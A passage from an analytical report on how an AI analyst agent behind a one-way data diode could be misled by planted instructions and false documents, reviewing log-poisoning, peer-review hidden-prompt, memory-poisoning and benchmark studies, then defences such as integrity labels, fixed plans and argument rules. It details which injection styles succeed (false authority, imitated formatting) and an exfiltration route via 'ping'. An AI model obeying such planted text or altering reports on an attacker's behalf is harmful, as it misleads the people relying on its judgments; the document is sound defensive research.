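| Threat present, report warns of it | 180 | 90 |
| No threat, report is "clear" | 760 | 760 |
| No threat, report warns of one | 40 | 40 |
| Clear reports that conceal a threat | 20 of 780 (2.6%) | 110 of 870 (12.6%) |

The risk behind a "clear" report is now almost five times what the reviewer believes. If the commander's rule is to send a patrol whenever the risk exceeds 5%, the commander will keep the patrol at home on mornings when the true risk is above 5%. The reviewer can't tell this from the report, because a false "clear" can have the same wording, format and tone as an honest one.

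If the text changed every warning on a threat morning to "clear", the risk would be 200 out of 960, or 20.8%, slightly higher than the 20% the commander would assume without a report.

A reviewer who counted clear reports over 100 mornings might notice an increase, since an honest agent would produce about 78, with a standard deviation of about 4, and the influenced agent about 87. But a quieter season could cause the same increase, and an adversary that interferes only on the Thursday of its convoy would leave no pattern to find.

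### What would make review effective

Reviewers need access to the original documents, including those the report doesn't cite. If they open only the cited sources, they will confirm that the agent summarised the article about the closure correctly, but they will miss the three reports about fuel trucks. Reading 20 of the 200 documents at random would give them only a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three.

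Reviewers also need time. At three minutes per document, reading all 200 would take ten hours. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review would have caught more. If the cell's reviewers caught false clear reports at the programmers' rate of 39% and left correct ones alone, the risk in the example would fall from 12.6% to about 8%.

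Military AI projects such as Agent Network aim to save this kind of time. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 would not have been checking anyone's conclusions, but the older cell had far more people who might have come across the fuel trucks themselves.

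People can become less careful in reviewing an agent's outputs when the agent has a good record. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. MeriTalk reports that Army Cyber Command plans to give its agents more autonomy as they demonstrate what they can do. Unless the command also tests them with hostile documents, their record will come mostly from times when nobody is trying to mislead them.

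Braga and colleagues propose recording how often people override the agent and how long they take to approve its recommendations. If reviewers almost never override it, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking its work. The cell could find out by inserting some false reports and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Evidence that the adversary's text can't have influenced helps most. Suppose the cell also has a camera by the road that shows vehicles on 80% of mornings with a threat and on 5% of the others, whatever the agent has read. If the report is clear and the camera shows nothing, the risk falls from 12.6% to 3.0%, close to the reviewer's initial estimate. A second copy of the agent reading the same 200 documents would help much less, and not at all if the article misled both copies on the same mornings. The drone could replace the camera, but only if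 someone other than the agent decides where it flies.

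## What experiments and real cases show

No published experiment appears to have put an AI agent behind a real data diode and tried to mislead it. Diode research, such as the tests by Story and den Besten, covers the hardware and whether files arrive intact. Prompt injection research mostly uses simulated inboxes, browsers and websites.

A language model reads the same tokens whether a document crossed a diode or came from an ordinary web server, so the diode can't change how the model reacts to a given text. It only changes what the attacker learns afterwards. A test without a diode can therefore still put the attacker in the same position, as long as the attacker writes the text in advance, has no other access to the system and gets nothing back. Several experiments and one large real case come close to these conditions.

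They do leave out the filters around the diode, which may convert files to another format, and this can remove hidden text. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, hid sentences in a PDF as white text on a white page and as tiny print. ChatGPT and a common text-extraction program picked up both. A commercial text-recognition service picked up both from the PDF file but neither from pictures of the pages. Google's Gemini website also picked up neither. An enclave whose filters turned every document into page images would lose most text hidden in these ways, but it would keep everything in normal print, including the two false reports about the road.

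### An AI analyst that reads attackers' logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang, describes a situation much like the enclave's. Some organisations use language models to read logs, the records computers keep of network traffic and logins, and to report signs of an attack. Intruders write part of these logs, because the system records the web addresses they request and the user names they try. They can put a message to the model in either of these. Pandey and Bhujang assumed an attacker who knows that a model will read the logs but doesn't know the model's instructions or see its output. The model had no tools and could only write text.

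They generated artificial logs and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, which had to label each one as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. They added four kinds of text to the malicious logs:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions;
- a false claim to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator;
- an imitation of the system's own formatting, which makes the log seem to end and a finished verdict seem to follow;
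- an instruction made to look like encoded data.

The experiment also compared four levels of protection. The first had none. The second put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The other two kept the tags and warning, but one added a filter for suspicious phrases and the other restricted the output to a few fixed forms. Four kinds of text, three tasks and four levels of protection make 48 conditions, each with 200 logs, 120 of them malicious.

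An attack on a label succeeded if the model labeled a malicious log benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or advised against escalating. A summary counted as manipulated if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or judged the activity harmless despite contrary evidence in the log. Each table cell gives the success rate without protection, then the rate with fixed output forms.

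| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Encoded appearance | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

These are raw success rates, and the experiment had no condition with harmless text to give a baseline to subtract. The encoded-looking text is a fairly good substitute. It never worked in any of its 12 conditions, so the model rarely, if ever, mistook these attacks for harmless traffic on its own. Nearly all of the 68% and the 96% must therefore be due to the planted text.

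Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with fixed output forms. Two kinds of text that hardly ever worked lower these averages. An attacker who had read the published results would use false authority and imitated formatting, for which the average success rate fell from about 51% to 24%.

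Fixed output forms didn't always help. When the model labelled logs, false authority succeeded 15% of the time with tags and a warning, but 33% of the time when fixed labels were added. With 120 logs in each condition, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction takes effect only after the model has read the false claim, and they think having few possible answers makes the model more likely to choose "benign". The cell's choice between "escalate" and "no action" is the same kind of restriction, so it offers no protection by itself.

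Some attacks are hard to detect. Without protection, imitated formatting manipulated 96% of summaries, or about 115 of 120, but Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" labels among them. The model had omitted the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. Monitoring software that looked only for that label would have missed all 115. One summary they reprint does describe an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic "classified as benign", so their count presumably covered only verdicts in a set form. A word search would have caught that summary, but it would not catch one that left the attack out, because there would be no word to search for.

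The rates are weak evidence about current models, because the experiment tested one small, old model on artificial logs. GPT-4o-mini also processed each log separately, so the planted text made up a large part of each input. In the enclave, a few planted documents would be mixed with nearly 200 others, some of which contradict them.

Such results also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier published findings. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time when the model labelled logs without protection, but the real rate was 0%, probably because developers had trained their models against that well-known trick. Newer models may have learned to resist false authority in the same way. But the experiment shows that an attacker who never receives a reply can change an AI analyst's conclusions without causing any tool request.

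### Hidden instructions that came out in official reviews

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI conference, hid instructions in submitted papers and found that some official reviews followed them. Some of the experts reviewing the papers had agreed not to use language models. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers drew two phrases for each paper at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI system to include both phrases in its review. Someone reading the PDF normally would not see the instruction.

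The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, from 506 reviewers who had promised not to use AI. A person checked each case. The conference then rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted themselves.

When the organisers wrote the instructions, they knew about as little as an adversary outside a data diode. They didn't know which model a reviewer would use or what the reviewer would ask it, and they never saw the exchange. Their phrases still appeared in hundreds of official reviews that experts had submitted as their own judgment. The reviewers could have deleted the phrases, and most had good reason to, because the method was public for almost the whole review period.

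The hidden text almost certainly caused the phrases to appear. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, and the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, so a comparison with harmless text would add almost no evidence.

However, the phrases were harmless, and a model that would include two odd phrases in a review might still refuse to recommend a bad paper. The organisers didn't measure whether the hidden text changed any reviewer's judgment, and they say they are not assessing the quality of the flagged reviews.

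The figure of 795 also doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how often the instruction failed. In the organisers' own tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If reviewers' models followed it exactly 80% of the time and every reviewer pasted in the result unchanged, the 795 cases would imply about 1,000 reviews written with AI, of which about 200 were missed. But an unknown number of reviewers probably rewrote the text or found and removed the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless users.

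NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her papers. An adversary who reuses a text across many documents could be discovered the same way, but only if someone in the cell opens the originals.

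### Planted text that reverses a verdict

Other peer-review experiments have measured whether planted text changes a judgment, which the ICML case could not. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and told them that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of submissions. The models reviewed each paper without planted text, with a short text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with one that did the opposite. Keuper used the same two texts for every paper and model. The table gives the share of scores in favour of acceptance for six of the models.

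| Model | No planted text | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Acceptance rates of up to 100% partly reflect the models' leniency, because several accepted almost everything without the praise. Keuper's abstract reports a usual rate above 95% in many models. The detailed results are slightly less extreme, with two of the ten models above 95% and two more at 94%. By comparison, 43% of human reviewers' scores favoured acceptance. The praise added only 6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 46 for GPT-5-mini, which was much stricter to begin with.

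The criticism is much stronger evidence of influence. It caused five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to go from accepting most of the papers to accepting none. A high starting acceptance rate can't explain this change, because the text pushed the models away from what they would otherwise have written.

Three models barely reacted to either text, but between 56% and 70% of their scores weren't on the conference's scale. They seem to have been bad at following instructions in general, including legitimate ones, so they would be poor choices for a secure reviewer. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. Newer results count against that as a general rule, since some of the most capable models of 2026 are also among the hardest to hijack.

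Keuper also compared the text of the reviews and found that the planted text had little effect on the section summarising the paper, even where it had reversed the verdict. This seems to conflict with the log experiment, where summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. The results probably differ because a review's summary describes a paper's contents, whereas summarising a log involves deciding whether an attack took place. Keuper's similarity measure was also broad and could easily miss one dropped sentence. A threat report is closer to the log summary because writing one requires judging what matters. But the review results suggest that a recommendation can also change while the summary above it stays accurate.

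Hidden text from real papers has worked less well. In June 2025, people discovered that several papers posted online contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these instructions in two papers that ICLR had rejected, with GPT-4o reviewing each version five times. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the hidden text had asked the model not to. In further tests, other instructions from real papers either had no effect or worked less well than those designed for the study.

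Collu and colleagues' own texts generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers with GPT-4o and also worked on o3, another OpenAI model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on how well the text suited the model. Planting several texts in one paper could partly make up for not knowing the model.

These results conflict less with Keuper's than they seem to. GPT-4o already gave the rejected papers about 8 out of 10, so praise could not raise their scores much, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The studies also used different models, and Keuper's text came before the paper, while the instruction from the real papers was at the end. With only five reviews of each version, the test by Collu and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as Keuper found with GPT-5-mini.

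An author who hides an instruction in a paper may never learn whether it worked, and the authors who did this in 2025 may have gained nothing. An adversary outside a diode faces the same uncertainty unless it practises on another system. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that tested such practice on 100 ICLR papers and three AI reviewers. Fixed hidden text raised the scores significantly. Text that the attackers had refined over a few rounds, using feedback from a substitute reviewer, could bring the scores close to the maximum. The attacks carried over only partly from one model to another.

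### Companies that try to bias AI recommendations

Businesses already plant text to try to change what other people's AI assistants recommend. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant with a lasting memory may store this and apply it to later questions on the same subject.

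Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools make it easy to add such a button to a website.

These figures count only attempts, and Microsoft did not report how often an assistant stored the instruction or how much its later recommendations changed. Microsoft illustrates the harm with an imaginary finance chief who commits millions to a supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended. It also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. The shopping and travel experiment by Wang and colleagues is much better evidence of an effect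 on recommendations, even though its users were simulated.

Clicking the button also puts the company's words where the user's own request would normally go, so the assistant can reasonably treat them as the user's. An article that crosses the diode lacks this advantage because it reaches the enclave's agent as outside material, which the agent's developers have trained it to trust less.

Like the adversary, a company normally acts without feedback, because it can't see the later conversations in which the assistant might recommend it. Trying costs almost nothing, and the company loses little if the assistant ignores the attempt. An adversary who is already writing false news articles can add text for AI readers just as cheaply, although it risks more if somebody notices.

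### Current frontier models

Attacks on the best current models succeed far less often than in most of these experiments. The most detailed figures come from system cards, in which AI developers report a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection from the security firm Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios involving programming, tools and graphical interfaces. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

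Other models were less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5%. The choice of model could therefore change a cell's risk about tenfold.

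The two figures for Opus 5 also suggest that repeated attempts are not independent. If each of 15 attempts independently had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The reported rate is 2.0%, and rounding can't explain all of the difference. Opus 4.8's reported rates are 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% for 15, while independent attempts would give about 7.2%. Sending more documents therefore helps the attacker somewhat less than it would if attempts were independent.

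If the benchmark's rate applied to the enclave, an adversary who planted five instructions in Thursday's documents would have at most about a 1% chance of success against Opus 5. For planted instructions, this is a serious objection to the argument that a one-way link leaves an agent open to influence, because an adversary using well-known tricks against the most robust models would nearly always fail.

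TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a simulated user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material that an agent reads. These are success rates per attempt in test environments, not estimates of how often a working system would fail. The 3.77% figure matters more for the enclave, because its adversary can reach the agent only through documents.

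Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 both appeared in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's card again has a section on prompt injection in agents. A cell should use the figures for the exact model it runs, since Anthropic's rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

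A low attack success rate on a fixed set of tests can also be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with its automatic safety check switched on. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent, and it succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Without containing any harmful instruction, the attack led the agent through reasonable-looking steps until the agent ran the attacker's code.

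The 720 clean runs are good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but very little evidence about any attack that was not included. Claude Code is also a public product, so an adversary who knew that the enclave ran a similar agent could practise on Claude Code. The tests by Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such practice can work, since attackers who could keep revising their texts sometimes succeeded even against Gemini 4 Argon.

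### Altered reports and misused tools

Most of these tests look for unauthorised actions, and none of the headline rates separates altered reports from misused tools. The Gray Swan scenarios cover programming, tool use and graphical interfaces, where an attacker usually wants the agent to do something. Dziemian and colleagues' paper on a public competition had co-authors from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to cause a specified action, although in some scenarios the agent also gave the user a false account of what it had done. The UK institute's contributions to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

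Safeguards that stop an agent from misusing tools may not protect the reports it writes. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The second wouldn't stop an agent from writing "no action" at the end of a threat report, so only the scan could help the cell, and only if the article contained an instruction.

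Where researchers have measured both, altered answers were much more common. In the browser experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, attackers who could revise their texts changed Claude Sonnet 5's answers on about 40% of the relevant tasks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against the same model was 5.9% within 15 attempts. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a cell that used the lower figure to estimate the risk to its threat reports could badly underestimate it.

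The risk that an agent will believe a false report is even harder to judge from these results. Benchmarks of planted instructions test whether a model ignores text that tries to direct it, so a model could get a perfect score and still conclude from two false news reports that the road is closed. The closest case with measurements is forged data, which Choi and colleagues found often got past defences that stopped planted instructions. But their forgeries misled the agent about who had written something, whereas the road reports openly come from a news site. To measure the risk from false reports, the cell would have to test its own agent with plausible ones and compare the results with those for harmless articles.

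## Measures that limit influence, and what each leaves

### Filtering at the link

The easiest place to stop a hostile document is in front of the diode, where the guard already scans for malware. The cell could also rebuild each file from its visible content, which destroys active code and most hidden text. It could then run a classifier, a small model trained to recognise injected instructions, and hold back any file it flags.

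These steps would stop many planted instructions, but how many depends on how the instructions are worded. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, notes that filtering text, marking untrusted passages and repeating the user's request around them all act on the surface form of the text. An attacker may get an instruction through by phrasing it in an unfamiliar way. *AttriGuard* gives an example that passed a detector called PromptArmor. The text presented leaking company messages as a routine step after a new colleague joins, and contained no order to disregard anything.

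The sentence "the road is closed for repairs" has the same characters whether the road is closed or open, so a filter that looks only at the document must treat it the same way in both cases. It either admits the false report or rejects honest closure notices too. To tell them apart, the filter would have to check the report against another source of information about the road.

Filters can slightly reduce shifts in emphasis. If the guard removes near-identical copies, an article that three sites reprint counts once, and the agent has less reason to write that three sources confirm its claims. But several different, accurate articles about another valley would still get through.

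### Forged data and defences built for instructions

Choi and colleagues tested such defences against agent data injection, their term for attacks that use forged data instead of an instruction. They ran GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 935 planted instructions and 108 forgeries. With no added defence, 0.2% of the instructions and 49.1% of the forgeries succeeded.

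| Added defence | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| Steps fixed in advance | 40.7% |
| Random codes on genuine data fields | 28.7% |
| Rules on tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The classifier flagged 326 of the 935 instructions and none of the forgeries. The second model, which judged whether each action fitted the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem. Most of the actions fitted the request because the agent was still doing the user's task, but with false data.

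Software adds a random code to the name of each genuine field, and a forger who can't guess the code can't imitate the field convincingly. The agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the codes. The forgeries that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a bank history, and the agent counted it with the rest. The two false road reports likewise don't need to imitate a trusted sender, because they are two more documents among the 200.

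### Integrity labels

Instead of trying to recognise hostile text, the cell can limit what the agent may do after reading any outside text. This is Biba's low-water mark policy. If program *s* reads file *o*, its integrity level becomes

ω′(*s*) = min(ω(*s*), ω(*o*)).

Ordinary computers have enforced the rule for decades. In 2001, *LOMAC* described a module that added it to standard Linux systems to protect critical files and processes from viruses and malicious remote users.

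*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to language-model agents in a system called FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Whatever the model writes gets the least trusted label in its context, because nobody can say precisely which inputs shaped the answer. Planted text can't change the label, even if it persuades the model. Before a consequential tool request goes ahead, ordinary software outside the model checks the labels on the request and its arguments, and refuses the request if any of them is untrusted.

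In the example enclave, an agent that has read only the commander's orders and the cell's sensor data may move the drone. It loses that authority once it opens a single press article, even an honest one that has nothing to do with the drone, and regains it only by restarting with a clean context.

FIDES softens this by hiding untrusted content from the model that plans the work. The software stores the article under a placeholder name, and the planning model sees only that name. It can pass the placeholder to a tool, or have a second model, which has no tools, read the article and store an answer under another placeholder. The planning model keeps its authority as long as it doesn't read the content behind either placeholder. For some tools, the rules can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

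Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its label checks switched off, and never with the checks on. GPT-4o is an old model, but the last result depends on correct labels and rules rather than on the model's resistance to planted text, because the checking software doesn't interpret the text.

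The cost appears in the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding untrusted content raised it only to 50%. Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rule forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the placeholders, and OpenAI's stronger o1 model did better.

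The more serious limit for the cell is that Costa and colleagues' count of zero excludes attacks that only altered text. They also treat replies to the user as inconsequential. In one of their examples, an agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. The labels keep a malicious email from triggering the message or choosing its recipient, but the email can still cause the second model to write an empty summary. A stricter rule could prevent this by also requiring the message to be trusted, but then the agent could not send any summary of untrusted emails. A threat report is the same kind of summary, and omitting the fuel trucks from it would be a milder form of the same failure.

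Later work makes the labels more useful without removing this limit. *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that persist from one query to the next. With lasting labels, Monday's note about the road would still count as untrusted on Thursday. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an integrity label records which sources influenced a piece of data, so a commander could see that the closure came from one local news site. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds labels and endorsement into a small programming language for agents. Its guarantee concerns probabilities because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

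### Who endorses the report

Under the low-water mark rule, a report based on press articles is untrusted, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that. For the commander to act on it, a person must endorse it by deciding to treat it as trustworthy enough. A commander who simply acts on the report also endorses it, perhaps without realising.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision explicit in PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. Its agent can see the labels and rules, so it can plan around them. When it needs to open an untrusted document, it can ask a person to endorse the document instead of approving each later action. For an email listing ten tasks, it can ask once instead of ten times. With o3-mini and no human help, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini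 and human help allowed, it needed a person 19.2 times over the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Fewer questions should mean less fatigue, but each answer matters more, because a person who wrongly endorses the email allows all ten actions rather than one. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests an agent would make when not under attack. They assumed that a reviewer would stop any harmful action that an injection caused, and did not test how well people judge. They also warn that an attacker may manipulate the information shown to the reviewer, and suggest displaying the labels, which the attacker can't alter.

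The reviewer also needs to know what they are vouching for. In PRUDENTIA, endorsement mainly means that a document is safe for the agent to act on. An officer who checks the article about the closure for planted instructions may find none and endorse it. But the cell needs someone to vouch that the road is closed, which requires calling the roads authority or looking at the road. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could raise a document's label automatically after an injection classifier passes it, but caution that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The classifier's approval also wouldn't help with a false report that contains no instructions, because the classifier doesn't check whether the report is true.

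### Fixing the steps before the agent reads

The agent can also commit to a list of steps before it opens any outside document. If the commander asks for a summary of the day's press, the agent plans to read the documents, summarise them and send the result to the commander. An instruction in an article to block a network address can't add a fourth step, because the software runs only the planned ones.

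Fixing the agent's steps in advance protects its choice of tools but not the values it passes to them. If the commander asks for the drone to go wherever the press reports most military activity, the steps are to find that place and send the drone there. An adversary can determine the place by influencing the press reports, without changing either step. In tests by Choi and colleagues, fixing the steps reduced the rate of successful forgeries only from 49.1% to 40.7%.

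A fixed plan also suits only some tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right steps depend on what the agent finds. By their count, 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo were data-dependent, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the messaging tasks. The cell's main task, to raise an alarm if the documents indicate a threat, is also data-dependent. The plan can include a branch for each outcome, but the contents of the documents then determine which branch the agent follows.

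*AttriGuard* allows more flexibility by testing each tool request. It reruns the agent's current step with the documents rewritten to weaken anything that directs the agent, while keeping the information needed for the task. If the request disappears or changes substantially, the software blocks it. None of the fixed attacks in the study succeeded, but the agent completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used roughly twice as much computation. When attackers knew the defence and could revise their texts, they succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in that test.

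A plain false statement would probably remain after the rewriting. *AttriGuard* explicitly excludes attacks that only change what the agent writes. It also excludes cases where the user leaves a decision entirely to a document's contents, such as by asking the agent to complete every task in a file that an attacker can edit.

### Narrow tools and fixed checks

The most dependable way to stop an agent from misusing a tool is to withhold the tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and have separate software check every request against a policy before it is carried out, with no way to bypass the check.

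The checks have to run where the agent can't interfere with them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents. All four put trusted and untrusted data into the same context and enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. In an operating system, by contrast, the kernel enforces such limits with privileges that ordinary programs don't have.

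Where the agent does need a tool, the cell can restrict the arguments. For example:

- The drone may go only to one of eight areas that the commander approved that morning.
- The agent may never block an address used by headquarters or by a unit the cell supports.
- Every block expires after an hour unless a person renews it.

These rules compare a few values with a list, so no wording in a document can override a refusal. They would prevent the blocking tool's worst outcome, in which the adversary uses it to cut the cell off from its own side.

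Rules of this kind fail in cases their writers overlooked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places but ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. The command itself was harmless, but injected text could get the agent to put secrets into its argument, the address to look up, and the attacker's server received them. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, rules on tools and arguments still let 22.2% of the forgeries through, although the agent remained nearly as useful as before, completing 81.4% of its ordinary tasks.

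A request can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If the road, the bridge and the depot are all among the eight approved areas, the checking software will accept a request for the bridge on the morning of the convoy. If the false reports persuade the agent that no flight is necessary, it makes no request, and the software has nothing to check.

### A short list of permitted answers

The cell could reduce the agent's output to a choice among a few answers, such as "escalate", "no action" and "unclear". An output *Y* with *N* possible values can carry only a limited amount of information about the attacker's text *A*:

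*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *H*(*Y*) ≤ log₂ *N*.

A choice among three answers can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. A choice among eight drone areas can carry at most 3 bits, and an unrestricted 32-bit network address can carry up to 32.

FIDES can attach such limits to its labels. If the second model may answer only yes or no, the label records that the answer is untrusted but contains at most 1 bit, and a policy may allow the planning model to use it in a consequential action. Costa and colleagues reason that one bit is very unlikely to deliver an injection. The main benefit of a short list of allowed answers is that the next program or model receives a single word, not a sentence that it could process as an instruction. Costa and colleagues left these labels out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so their results don't measure how well the labels work.

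The number of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, which is unrelated to how much harm each one does. The adversary needs only "no action" on Thursday, and that answer is on the list. The limit is also loose over a longer campaign, since 30 mornings with three possible answers add up to as much as 47.5 bits. A short list also doesn't make the judgment behind the answer more reliable. In the security-log experiment, one kind of attack worked better when the model had to choose from fixed labels.

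The cell would gain more by changing what each answer can do. If the drone watches the road every morning by standing order and the agent can only request additional flights, a false "no action" does not cancel the morning patrol. The adversary can still cause false alarms and use up the additional flights, and the cell has to fly a daily patrol that it will often not need.

### Independent corroboration

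In his 1995 essay, Libicki suggested protecting a system from false readings by using sensors "redundant by type and distribution" and dividing decisions sensibly between people and machines. If the sensors are of different kinds and in different places, an adversary has to fool several of them at once. For messages, he suggested digital signatures, which would expose a forged order from headquarters.

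How much a second source helps depends on whether it fails on the same mornings as the first. Suppose the adversary can subvert each of two sources with probability *p*, and the correlation between the two failures is *r*. The probability that both fail is

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between failures (*p* = 30%) | Both sources fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
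| 1 (always fail together) | 30.0% |

Two copies of one model that read the same 200 documents are close to the bottom row. The same problem arises if the cell has two good sources but one model reads both and makes the same mistake about each. For example, a planted instruction to ignore signs of vehicles could lead the model to dismiss the press reports and then describe the vehicles in a camera image as farm traffic.

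Using models from two different developers would help against planted instructions, because a text that works on one often fails on another. It would help much less against the false road reports, which any competent reader might believe.

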